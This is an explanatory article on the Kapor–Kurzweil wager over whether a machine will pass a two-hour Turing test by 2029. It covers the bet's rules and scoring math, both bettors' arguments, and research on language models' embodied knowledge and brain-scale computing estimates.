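# The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029

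## The bet and what its rules count as passing

The Kapor–Kurzweil bet is a public wager on whether a machine will pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with hidden humans and machines and try to tell which are which. Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus Development, predicted in 2002 that no machine would pass by then. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took the other side. Each man put up $10,000, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity. As of December 2026, the bet is open.

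Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about whether a machine can talk convincingly about human experience without having had any, and about how far exponential progress in computing and brain science would take AI in 27 years. They agreed on written rules for a test much harder than most of those in the news. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have already passed five-minute tests. The bet's interviews last two hours each, and the machine must meet a second requirement besides persuading the judges that it is human.

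### Turing's game and his forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that people could settle by experiment. He started from a parlour game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer typed questions from an interrogator who has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

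Retellings tend to leave out that comparison. The philosopher Jack Copeland argued in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper that the man–woman game is part of the scoring, because the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as men do in that game.

The numbers people usually attach to the Turing test come from a different passage, which Turing offered as a forecast and not as a pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least three times in ten.

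Turing also admitted that the game puts the machine at a disadvantage, because it has to hide what it does better than people. In one of his sample exchanges, the answer to an addition problem comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. A machine might also think in a way quite unlike ours and lose because its answers didn't seem human. Copeland concluded that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary for it. So a win for Kapor would not show that the machines of 2029 cannot think.

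Whether a pass would prove much is more disputed. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that an enormous table of ready-made replies could in principle pass while plainly not thinking. Copeland answered that nobody could store or search such a table in the actual world, and that Turing needed his criterion to hold only there. The bettors did not have to settle this argument, because the stake depends only on the test's result. But Kurzweil did claim that no set of tricks would get a machine through a *properly designed* test, so much depends on how the test is designed.

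### Long Bets and the stake

The bet was the first on Long Bets, a service that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started in 2002 under the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. *Wanna Bet?*, the launch article in WIRED, describes the service as a way to make people who predict the future bet money on their predictions, with the terms kept public until the date arrives (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002). Most early bettors risked the minimum of $1,000 a side. Five months after the launch, another article called *Wanna Bet?* listed the Kapor–Kurzweil bet as the largest so far (Harmon, 2002).

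Long Bets' page for the bet, *Bet 1* (2002), lists Kapor as the predictor and Kurzweil as the challenger, so the prediction on record is that no machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

The general terms of Long Bets require both sides to pay at the start, as a donation to the Long Now Foundation, which invests the money. Half of any growth pays for running the service and the other half is added to the eventual gift, so the charity could receive well over the original sum. The odds are always even and there are no partial wins. If both bettors are alive when the bet comes due and agree on who won, their agreement settles it. Otherwise, the foundation decides. If Kapor became convinced that he had lost, he could presumably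 concede and avoid a dispute over procedure.

### Who runs the test, and who pays

The "Turing Test General Rules" set out the procedure. Kurzweil (2002) prepared them in consultation with Kapor and published them in *A Wager on the Turing Test* on 9 April. He observed that Turing had not specified how long the questioning should last or how sophisticated the judge and the human players should be. The rules fix the length exactly but mostly leave the question of sophistication to a committee.

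The Turing Test Committee has three members. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it. Those two members choose a third to represent the middle ground, and the Long Now Foundation chooses if they cannot agree. Because the bet runs for 27 years, either bettor could become unavailable, in which case the foundation fills his seat with someone who can best represent the views in his published argument.

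The committee writes the detailed procedure, which covers equipment, instructions to everyone involved, and checks on the integrity of the proceedings. Its main task is to prevent cheating. Where the general rules don't address an issue, it should follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can. It must also set its own method for breaking deadlocks. Because the committee has one partisan from each side, its neutral member may end up making many of the decisions.

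Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session, which is an official run of the test. Whoever calls it selects or supplies a single computer. A committee member who wants a session before the final one in 2029 must find the money for it, and the foundation may refuse to hold more than two early sessions if more would be too great an administrative burden. Kurzweil can therefore count on two early attempts, if he can fund them, and one at the end. The rules contain nothing explicit about who pays for the final session. It is odd that they let others choose the computer, since Kurzweil is the one with a reason to bring the strongest.

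The document begins by defining "Computer" and "Human." A "Computer" is any nonbiological intelligence, including its hardware and software, built with any technology. It may not contain a biological human or biological neurons, but it may contain artificial emulations of neurons. A "Human" is a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, without genetic enhancement or intelligence enhanced by implants or external computers. This second definition applies to the committee and the judges as well as the people who compete with the machine. In 2002, its purpose was presumably to prevent machine-enhanced people from raising the standard the machine had to meet or serving as judges.

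### Two hours with each candidate

A session consists of at least three trials. For each trial, the committee appoints three judges and three human foils, whom the judges interview alongside the machine. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by text, as in 2001 instant messaging, with no voice or pictures.

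Each judge does eight hours of interviewing, which makes 24 hours for a trial and at least 72 for a session. The machine has to keep up its performance for six hours in a trial and at least 18 in a session. Each of its conversations lasts 24 times as long as the one in Turing's forecast.

In 2014, the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, and people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet. Kurzweil called this premature. He had chatted with the program himself and found that it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be*, written for the Long Now Foundation, noted that the bet's two-hour interviews clearly set it apart from that test, and assumed that they would make a machine much easier to spot. That assumption is reasonable for a program with Goostman's faults, but less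 clearly so for one that can keep track of a conversation.

The human foils and the machine are both told to answer in as human a way as possible. In Turing's version, the second player was there to help the interrogator. In the bet, a foil competes to be judged the most human candidate and may lie to do so, because every candidate is free to make up a life history. This freedom matters most to the machine, which has no human past to report. Kurzweil considered the need to invent one a handicap, because the foils can rely on memory while the machine has to make up a biography and keep it consistent under questioning, which he thought most people could not do well. But if candidates had to tell the truth, a judge could identify the machine by asking whether it was one.

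### The two votes

After the interviews, each judge decides whether each candidate is human or machine. The computer passes the human determination test if at least two of the three judges call it human.

Then each judge ranks the four candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer passes the rank order test if its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three foils. The median is the middle of the three judges' ranks, so a single eccentric judge cannot move it far. The computer has to pass both tests.

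The table works through two invented cases. In each list of ranks, the first number comes from the first judge, and so on.

| Candidate | Ranks, case 1 | Median | Ranks, case 2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Foil A | 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Foil B | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 4, 2, 4 | 4 |

In case 1 the computer's median rank is 2, which is below foil A's, equal to foil B's and above foil C's. A tie counts in the computer's favour, so it passes the rank order test even though no judge thought it the most human of the four. In case 2 its median is 1, below those of all three foils, so it fails, and it would fail even if two judges had called it human.

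It is possible but odd for a judge to rank the computer least human and still call it human, since a consistent judge would then have to think all four candidates are human. The rank order test catches a machine that no judge is sure enough to call a computer but that every judge finds slightly less convincing than the others. It also partly restores Turing's original scoring, which assessed the machine's performance only by comparison with a human's.

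### Why a perfect mimic can fail

Suppose that each judge, independently of the others, calls the computer human with probability *p*. Exactly two of them do so with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three with probability *p*³. The chance of passing the human determination test is the sum:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each judge guesses "human" or "machine" at random, *p* is 0.5 and the computer passes half the time. If the judges know that one of the four is a machine, cannot tell which, and pick one at random, each will wrongly pick a human three times in four. Then *p* is 0.75 and the computer passes 84% of the time, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person would still fail this half of the test in about 16% of trials.

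The rank order test is harsher. Suppose the judges see no difference between the candidates, so each ranks the four at random. Only one candidate can have a median of 4, since that takes two of the three ranks of 4. A computer with a median of 3 therefore always has at least two foils level with it or below it, so it passes, as does a computer with a median of 4. A computer with a median of 1 always fails, because only one candidate can have that median and all three foils are then above it. With a median of 2, the result depends on ties, as in case 1. Medians of 3 and 4 together account for half of all outcomes, and the medians of 2 that pass add another sixteenth, so the computer passes in 9/16 of outcomes, or about 56%.

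If each judge also names the bottom-ranked candidate as the machine and calls the rest human, then any computer that passes the rank order test also passes the other test. So a flawless imitation of a person would pass the whole trial only 56% of the time. The computer has to finish roughly in the upper half of the field, and four equally convincing candidates cannot all do that. A machine could improve its odds by seeming more human than the foils.

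### What the rules leave open

The largest gap in the rules is that they require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. Read literally, they define a pass by the votes at the end of one set of interviews, so one successful trial might be enough. But requiring three trials seems to make little sense if two failures would not count.

If the trials are independent, the perfect mimic has a 92% chance of winning a three-trial session when one pass is enough, 59% when it needs two, and 18% when it needs all three. Requiring only one pass also helps weaker machines. A machine that passes a trial only 20% of the time has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three, but less than a 1% chance of passing all three. It is also unclear whether each trial uses new judges and foils. If the same people took part in every trial, the trials would not be independent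 and these figures would change.

The rules also don't say whether the committee's instructions to the judges should mention that exactly one candidate is a machine. Judges who know this will try to pick out the machine. If they don't know, they can call every candidate human, which makes the human determination test easier to pass, so the result would depend mainly on the rank order test. But the rules are public, and they specify one computer and three human foils. Unless the committee finds judges who have never read them, it should probably assume the judges know there is exactly one machine.

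The committee also chooses the judges, using its "best judgment". Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator, while Kapor assumes a smart one who is determined to expose the machine. An expert who has spent years probing language models and a member of the public with two hours free would both be eligible, and they could easily reach different verdicts on the same system.

The definition of a Human is the most outdated part of the rules. It excludes people who have enhanced their intelligence with machine intelligence, and it gives the use of an external computer as an example. Read literally, it already excluded most plausible foils in 2002, as well as both bettors. Now that AI use is common, it would leave almost nobody to sit on the committee, judge or compete. The workable reading is that no judge or foil may get help from a machine during the interviews, which the committee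 could enforce by supervising them and giving them access only to the chat window. This departs somewhat from the text, which defines the person rather than their conduct during the test. A foil who has written with an AI system every day for years may have picked up some of its habits, and a judge looking for machine-like prose might rate that foil as less human, which would help the computer.

### How the rules can change

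The committee can fill some of these gaps when it writes the detailed procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules only if they both agree. If either is unavailable, the committee must make the change instead. In either case, the rules can be changed only if they are inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or if they conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine.

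The clause on enhanced humans seems to be an example of the last of these. The rules also don't give a number of trials, which is harder to classify because an omission is not strictly an inconsistency, and each man has an obvious interest in how the other reads it. It would be sensible to settle the question before anyone has chosen a computer. The wording had not changed when Kurzweil reposted the rules in July 2020, eighteen years after they first appeared.

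## Kapor's argument that a machine without human experience would be exposed

On the day the rules appeared, Kapor and Kurzweil also published their reasons for betting. Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a machine with no experience of human life could not keep up a conversation about it. His essay is informal, but the main argument comes down to five steps:

1. The conversation has no set subject, so a judge can ask about anything in human experience or imagination.
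2. People's bodies, surroundings, emotions and self-awareness shape how they think.
3. Most of what people know about these things is tacit, meaning that they know it from experience but do not, or cannot, put it into words. It is therefore not in books.
4. A machine that learns from text will lack this knowledge.
5. A smart judge who is bent on exposing the machine will find out what it lacks.

Kurzweil did not dispute that judges could ask about any subject. Kapor took this to include links between subjects, so a judge could, for example, ask a candidate to connect a painting with a family quarrel. He accepted that computers might show some creativity, but doubted that they could "weave things together in new ways" as well as people can.

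He was more generous about tests of knowledge, and could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both relied on remembering facts. IBM's Watson system beat two of the show's greatest champions in 2011. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, and much stronger models have followed. Neither result counts against Kapor's argument, since he had allowed for both. But the SAT tests reading and mathematical reasoning more than stored facts, so he may have conceded more than he meant to.

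### Bodies, emotions and awareness

Kapor described people as physical creatures whose experience depends as much on interacting with their surroundings as on thinking. He argued that emotion is at least as basic as cognition and limits what people can think. He also believed that people can reflect on themselves and take part in something spiritual. A computer has no body, senses, feelings or awareness, so in his view it cannot have the experiences that people draw on when they talk to each other.

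Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, accepted much of this description but denied that it ruled out a machine passing. Machines would have bodies too, he wrote, whether physical or in virtual reality. He agreed with Kapor about emotion and called perceiving emotion and responding to it appropriately the most complex thing people do, but he saw no reason engineers could not come to understand it. He also distinguished what a conscious being can do from whether it has inner experience. A machine might need a model of itself and its relations with others to pass, but the Turing test measures only performance, so it does not have to settle whether the machine has inner experience.

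The point about performance seems right. The judges vote based on text, so a lack of inner experience can make the machine fail only if it changes what the machine writes. Kapor thought it would, because a machine that had never lived a human life couldn't learn what people learn from living one. The point about bodies has mattered less so far, because the systems that do well in short Turing tests have no bodies.

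### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Kapor thought that supporters of intelligent machines had to explain how a computer would get the knowledge it needed. He understood Kurzweil's answer to be that it would scan books and other print. Kapor objected that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning builds on it. A machine that learned from scanned books might become a kind of savant, he argued, but a judge could tell it apart from an ordinary person as easily as she could a human savant.

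Kurzweil said Kapor's most compelling argument was that most experience is not book learning. He replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing huge amounts of human interaction on the web.

Language models learned mostly from text, which puts them closer to the approach Kapor attacked than to the one Kurzweil defended. But besides books, that text included a great deal of online conversation, in which ordinary people complained about back pain or asked strangers whether to leave their husbands. To that extent, Kurzweil's remark about the web was a good guess.

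Kapor also inferred that because nobody has written tacit knowledge down, nobody could learn it from writing, which does not follow. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball". Most of them couldn't state the rule, so their knowledge of it is tacit, but a reader can pick it up from enough examples. Language models learned most of their grammar this way.

Even with colour, which seems to depend on seeing, people who have been blind from birth often have consistent associations that they acquired through language, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 men with that condition and 66 without it to match 12 colours with 20 emotions. The two groups' answers had a correlation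 of 0.82 when the colours appeared as words and 0.80 when they appeared as patches, where 1 would be a perfect match. So people can lack an experience and still talk about it much as others do.

The evidence from colour-blind and blind people shows that language can make up for one missing kind of experience, but a machine has to make up for every kind at once. Colour-blind men can still see many colours, and *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), in comparing blind people with language models, points out that blind people can draw on touch and hearing.

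### What language models know about bodies and feelings

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Kapor's claim. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, using the instructions given to people in two earlier surveys. Some scales covered emotion and other general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or by moving a particular part of the body.

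The researchers then compared each model with individual people. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person would.

| What the scales measure | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and general qualities | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Kapor was partly right about the senses and movement. The models did worst on movement, and Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe it less often, which is very close to Kapor's own argument. But emotion was also central to what he thought a computer could not know about, and GPT-4 matched people on every emotion scale. This is a modest sort of emotional knowledge, since someone can know that "funeral" is a sad word without knowing much about grief.

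GPT-4 also produced every human-level result on the senses and movement. Its training included images, while GPT-3.5 learned from text alone, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. That fits Kapor's view that perception supplies something text does not. However, GPT-4 was also stronger in other ways, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of images from that of other improvements. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, by contrast, reports that models with visual training did no better than their text-only counterparts on a test of sensory contrasts, where most models got only 50–70% of the answers right.

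A machine may not need a body to narrow the gap, because researchers can put tacit knowledge into writing by asking enough people about it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes recent work in which models' ratings improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings.

The four models that Xu and colleagues tested are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In its rating task, the models judged how strongly 751 nouns relate to things like colour, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

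The results were very different when the models had to come up with their own associations. The researchers gave them 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations associated with each. They sorted the answers into senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and verbal association, then checked whether each word drew the same kinds of answer from models as from people. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.37, against about 0.97 between groups of people. A second experiment with other words gave 0.33 against 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled humans.

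Chlapanis and colleagues concluded that models can recover much of this knowledge when someone asks for it directly, but do not use it as people do when speaking freely. Inside two small models, they also found patterns of activity that tracked sensory, emotional and social meaning. Strengthening the pattern for inner states made one model mention them more often. These findings differ from Kapor's prediction that the machine "does not know and cannot know", because these models seem to contain a fair amount of knowledge that they don't mention unprompted.

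### What a judge could use

A difference that shows up across hundreds of words may be hard to see in one conversation. The 0.97 figure measures how closely the averages of two groups of people agree, and any one person would match the average less well. A judge in the bet meets individuals, some of whom will talk about justice without mentioning feelings. The models in the study were also following instructions written for the original human participants. In the bet, the machine is instructed to seem human, and its developers can prepare it for that.

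UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that in short chats, people took the GPT-4.5 model for a human 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person. Without such prompts, models did much worse. A persona prompt gives a model no new experience of the world, so the models' manner had probably given them away more than any gap in their knowledge of human life.

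The bet's text-only format further weakens Kapor's argument. To prove that they are human, the human foils can use only knowledge they can put into words, and other people have probably written similar things. Kapor said that people speak of their physical experiences to each other in many meaningful ways, and a good deal of that talk is now online for a model to learn from.

One version of Kapor's argument survives this. Experience lets people answer questions that nobody has asked before. Asked how they would pick a coin off the floor while holding a sleeping baby, people can imagine the movement and describe it, even if they have never read an account of it. The question prompts them to put some of their tacit knowledge into words. A judge could spend much of a two-hour interview on questions like this, and the weak results on movement suggest that movement would be a sensible topic to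 start with. But rating how much a word involves the torso is very different from solving a practical problem, so those results do not show that a current model would fail. The judge would also have to allow for people who give vague or clumsy answers.

No smart and determined judge of the kind Kapor described has yet had a proper chance to expose a machine. Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, rightly objected that fooling many people briefly does not show that a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. Over a long interview, the machine also has to keep its invented life story consistent. Kurzweil, who bet that a machine would succeed, thought this meant it would need to surpass human intelligence to pass for a person.

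### AI's record and the brain as a computer

Kapor also pointed to a pattern of over-optimism about AI that began in the 1950s, when programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems encouraged hopes of intelligent machines. His main example was the expert systems of the 1980s, which were supposed to match human specialists by applying stored facts and rules. Investors backed start-ups that built them, but many of those companies failed when the programs turned out to be fragile and useful only in narrow fields. Kapor said he was criticising people with extreme views, not most AI researchers.

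This was a good reason to distrust confident forecasts in 2002, including Kurzweil's, but it is a weaker reason to doubt a machine that works differently. Kurzweil agreed that expert systems were limited, and said that much criticism of AI was really criticism of that one approach. He thought human intelligence relied more on recognising patterns than on following rules. He also complained that Kapor had overlooked hundreds of narrower uses of AI that were already succeeding. Expert systems faced a version of the tacit-knowledge problem, because specialists often could not state the rules they followed. Language models don't need specialists to state those rules, because they learn from examples of what people write.

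Kapor's other historical argument was about metaphors. Scientists had compared the heart to a pump and the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he predicted that the comparison of the brain to a computer would give way too. He doubted that it would ever be a basis for building human-level machines. The switchboard is a better example for his argument than the pump, because the heart is in fact a pump, and surgeons can implant mechanical ones that do its work.

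Kapor aimed this argument at Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods. He said nobody knew whether information processing was enough to explain human mental activity, and pointed to the hormones that regulate emotion and, through emotion, thought. Kurzweil replied that the hormonal system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. Kapor may well have been right that the plan assumed too much. But nobody built today's language models by scanning a brain, so they could pass the test even if the brain is a poor match for a computer.

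### Kapor's later statements

A search turned up no statement by Kapor about the bet since 2022, so his current view is unknown. In December 2025 he was the guest on *Mitch Kapor* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI. According to the episode's summary, he described AI as a massive wave of disruptive innovation, said that technologists tend to be too optimistic about solving human problems with technology, and argued that self-regulation by the large AI companies would probably fail. The summary does not mention the bet, and these opinions are consistent with expecting either side to win.

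## Kurzweil's argument from exponential progress

Kurzweil made his own case in *A Wager on the Turing Test: Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). Where Kapor asked what a machine could ever know, Kurzweil started from how fast computers were improving. His argument needs five premises:

1. Computing power grows exponentially, and goes on doing so when one technology replaces another.
2. Hardware will match the human brain before 2020.
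3. Brain scanning and modelling will reveal the brain's methods well enough for engineers to copy them.
4. A machine built on those methods can get its education by reading and by dealing with people, much faster than a person can.
5. No trick short of human-level intelligence will get a machine through a well-designed Turing test.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast came true early, but his forecast about brain science, which was supposed to supply the software, has not come true.

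### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement also rises. It is broader than Moore's law, which concerns only integrated circuits. In a March 2025 interview, he traced one curve from the relays of 1939 through vacuum tubes and single transistors to modern chips (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025). His side of the bet depends on the broader claim because any one technology may reach its limits before 2029.

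In his reply to Kapor, Kurzweil said that the power of these technologies was doubling every year and the rate of "paradigm shift" every decade. The next 30 years would therefore bring 140 years of progress at the 2002 rate. He seems to have reached 140 by counting each decade at the speed it attains by its end, which gives 20 + 40 + 80. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is

(10 / ln 2) × (2³ − 1) ≈ 101 years.

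That is still a lot of progress, but nobody has a unit for paradigm shifts, so neither figure is much use as a forecast.

Computing power is easier to check. TOP500 ranks the world's fastest publicly known supercomputers by their speed on a standard benchmark. The leader in June 2013 reached 33.86 petaflop/s (1 petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second), according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). The leader in November 2026, a Chinese machine called LineShine, reached 2,198 petaflop/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The top speed therefore increased 65-fold in a little over 13 years, or doubled every 2.2 years. Doubling every year would have increased it about 11,000-fold.

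Kurzweil prefers to measure calculations per dollar, which supports his argument better. He told TWiT that the same money bought 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939, a doubling roughly every 18 months. So the exponential growth is real and has lasted through several technologies. The evidence for yearly doubling is weaker, and supercomputer records since 2013 don't show the acceleration the law is named for.

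### Has hardware matched the brain?

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 operations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

That equals 20 petaflop/s, if one of his operations counts as one of the computer's. The American supercomputer Titan fell just short, at 17.59 petaflop/s. China's Tianhe-2 took the record in June 2013 with 33.86, more than six years before Kurzweil's deadline. By June 2026, even the hundredth-fastest machine reached 21.85, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The price has also fallen. At Kurzweil's 2025 figure of half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, hardware matching his estimate cost about $40,000.

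Later estimates support Kurzweil's total better than they support his inputs. *Hostages* (2026) gives about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, so his 10¹⁴ connections are at the bottom of the range. His 200 operations a second looks far too high if it is meant as a firing rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, thought that a neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. But he also allowed up to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, which makes up much of the difference. After consulting more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, based on published estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷.

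Copying the brain's internal workings may take much more computing power. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

| Estimate | Operations a second | LineShine's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 110 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2,200 |
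| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 220 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2.2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 1/4,500 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 1/4,500,000 |

The meaning of "matching" the brain is not obvious here. Carlsmith compared the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. You can ask how many bricks it would take to bridge the same river, but the steel bridge has no brick count of its own. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that brains do not perform computer arithmetic, so any figure depends on a rough translation. Still, a machine that wins the bet has to converse like a person and does not have to reproduce the chemistry of a cell. For that purpose, Kurzweil's hardware forecast looks right.

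### Would brain science supply the software?

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year and that working models followed closely behind the data. But AI Impacts noticed that he never derived a date from this progress. Even if knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, it could have started from such a low base that 2029 was much too early.

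Kurzweil thought the task was manageable because the genome is compact. Since the genome specifies the brain's initial design, he argued, that design could not be hopelessly complicated. The arithmetic supports part of this argument. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. Naming the target of each of 10¹⁴ connections would take about 37 bits per connection, which in total is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. The genome therefore cannot list the brain's wiring and has to contain something more like rules for growing a brain that then learns from experience.

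A short set of rules can still be very hard to discover. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the genome's rules, which work only inside a living cell and rely heavily on its chemistry. The genome argument limits how much there is to learn about the initial design, but it gives little idea of how long learning it will take.

Kapor doubted that information processing could account for human mental activity, calling this "an assumption, not a result," and his doubt applies to this whole plan. Kurzweil agreed that the brain mixes digital control with analogue methods rather than working purely in bits, but he said that digital machines could emulate those methods and that engineers could also build analogue machines. He suspected that Kapor had in mind some further ingredient that no machine could have. Kurzweil thought the scale of the nervous system was enough to explain the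 subtlety of human behaviour.

It is still an assumption, but for the bet Kurzweil needs only the narrower assumption that information processing is enough to produce convincing conversation. Language models have made this narrower assumption much easier to believe.

Brain science has moved more slowly than Kurzweil hoped. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains and a fall in the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 to $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody has simultaneously recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. Kurzweil's plan also requires working out what a circuit does from its structure, which researchers cannot do reliably.

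Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that the effective bandwidth of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Kurzweil wrote about scanning resolution, which is a different measure, but yearly doubling over the same period would have given an increase of more than 100,000-fold. The team thinks fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so lack of effort may explain some of the delay. Whatever the cause, a complete account of the human brain's methods by 2029 looks very unlikely.

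### The route that language models took

Engineers built conversational machines without that account. A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple units whose connections change during training. In 2002 Kurzweil expected "biologically inspired" machines that would be massively parallel and self-organising, and language models are both. He also expected a system of many systems, each with its own methodology, as in the brain, and he thought analogue hardware would be an important trend. Today's leading models instead apply one general method very widely and run on digital chips.

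The method works because, as Carlsmith put it, training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write. Developers did not have to learn how the brain handles a joke before building a system that handles one. The genome argument arguably fits this method better than the one Kurzweil used it to support, because the code that sets up a language model is short and training supplies nearly everything else.

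Kurzweil's brain estimate also leaves out training, because it covers only the computation needed to *run* a mind. Carlsmith gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played about 5 million games of Go in training, far more than any person could. For language, *Hostages* puts the training text of the largest networks at around 10¹³ words or word-pieces, compared with the 10⁸ to 10⁹ words a person encounters by adulthood. The networks process at least 10,000 times as much text as a person does, in a matter of months.

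So Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn by reading and finish sooner than a person. But these machines learn much less from each word, and they use megawatts of power where the brain uses about 20 watts. A machine that had copied the brain's methods would presumably need less text and less power. Companies also have people judge a model's answers and then train the model on the judgements. In 2025 Kurzweil compared this to learning from a game that the model has won.

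Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes that cause a person's behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. Inventing memories would be a serious failure in a copy of a person, but the bet's rules allow it.

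### Would a pass by 2029 vindicate the argument?

Kurzweil does not need his fifth premise to win the bet. If a machine can pass by some method that falls short of human intelligence, he still wins, and probably sooner. The premise does affect what a win would mean. It also risks becoming circular, because someone who holds it can blame a badly designed test whenever an unintelligent machine passes. That objection is harder to make here because both men accepted the written rules in advance.

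A pass by 2029 would support part of Kurzweil's argument about timing, because extrapolating computing power would have given a better forecast than any of the expert consensuses he recalls. Kurzweil first gave that year in 1999, and by his account most experts thought it absurdly early. His recollections of their consensus vary. In 2014 he recalled that a Stanford conference had expected the milestone in "hundreds of years, if ever", and in 2025 he put the figure at 100 years. He says the consensus at a Dartmouth conference in 2006 was 25 to 50 years, or 2031 at the earliest.

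Kurzweil also disagreed with his teacher Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. According to Wink's *The Singularity is Nearer*, a set of notes on Kurzweil's 2024 book of the same name, Kurzweil considered computation the important ingredient, while Minsky thought in the 1990s that algorithms could do the job. Language models support Kurzweil's view. When his TWiT interviewer asked whether AI had improved only because computation had, he called computation "a necessary capability" and credited better software with some of the improvement. This claim is weaker than the one he made in 2002 and better supported.

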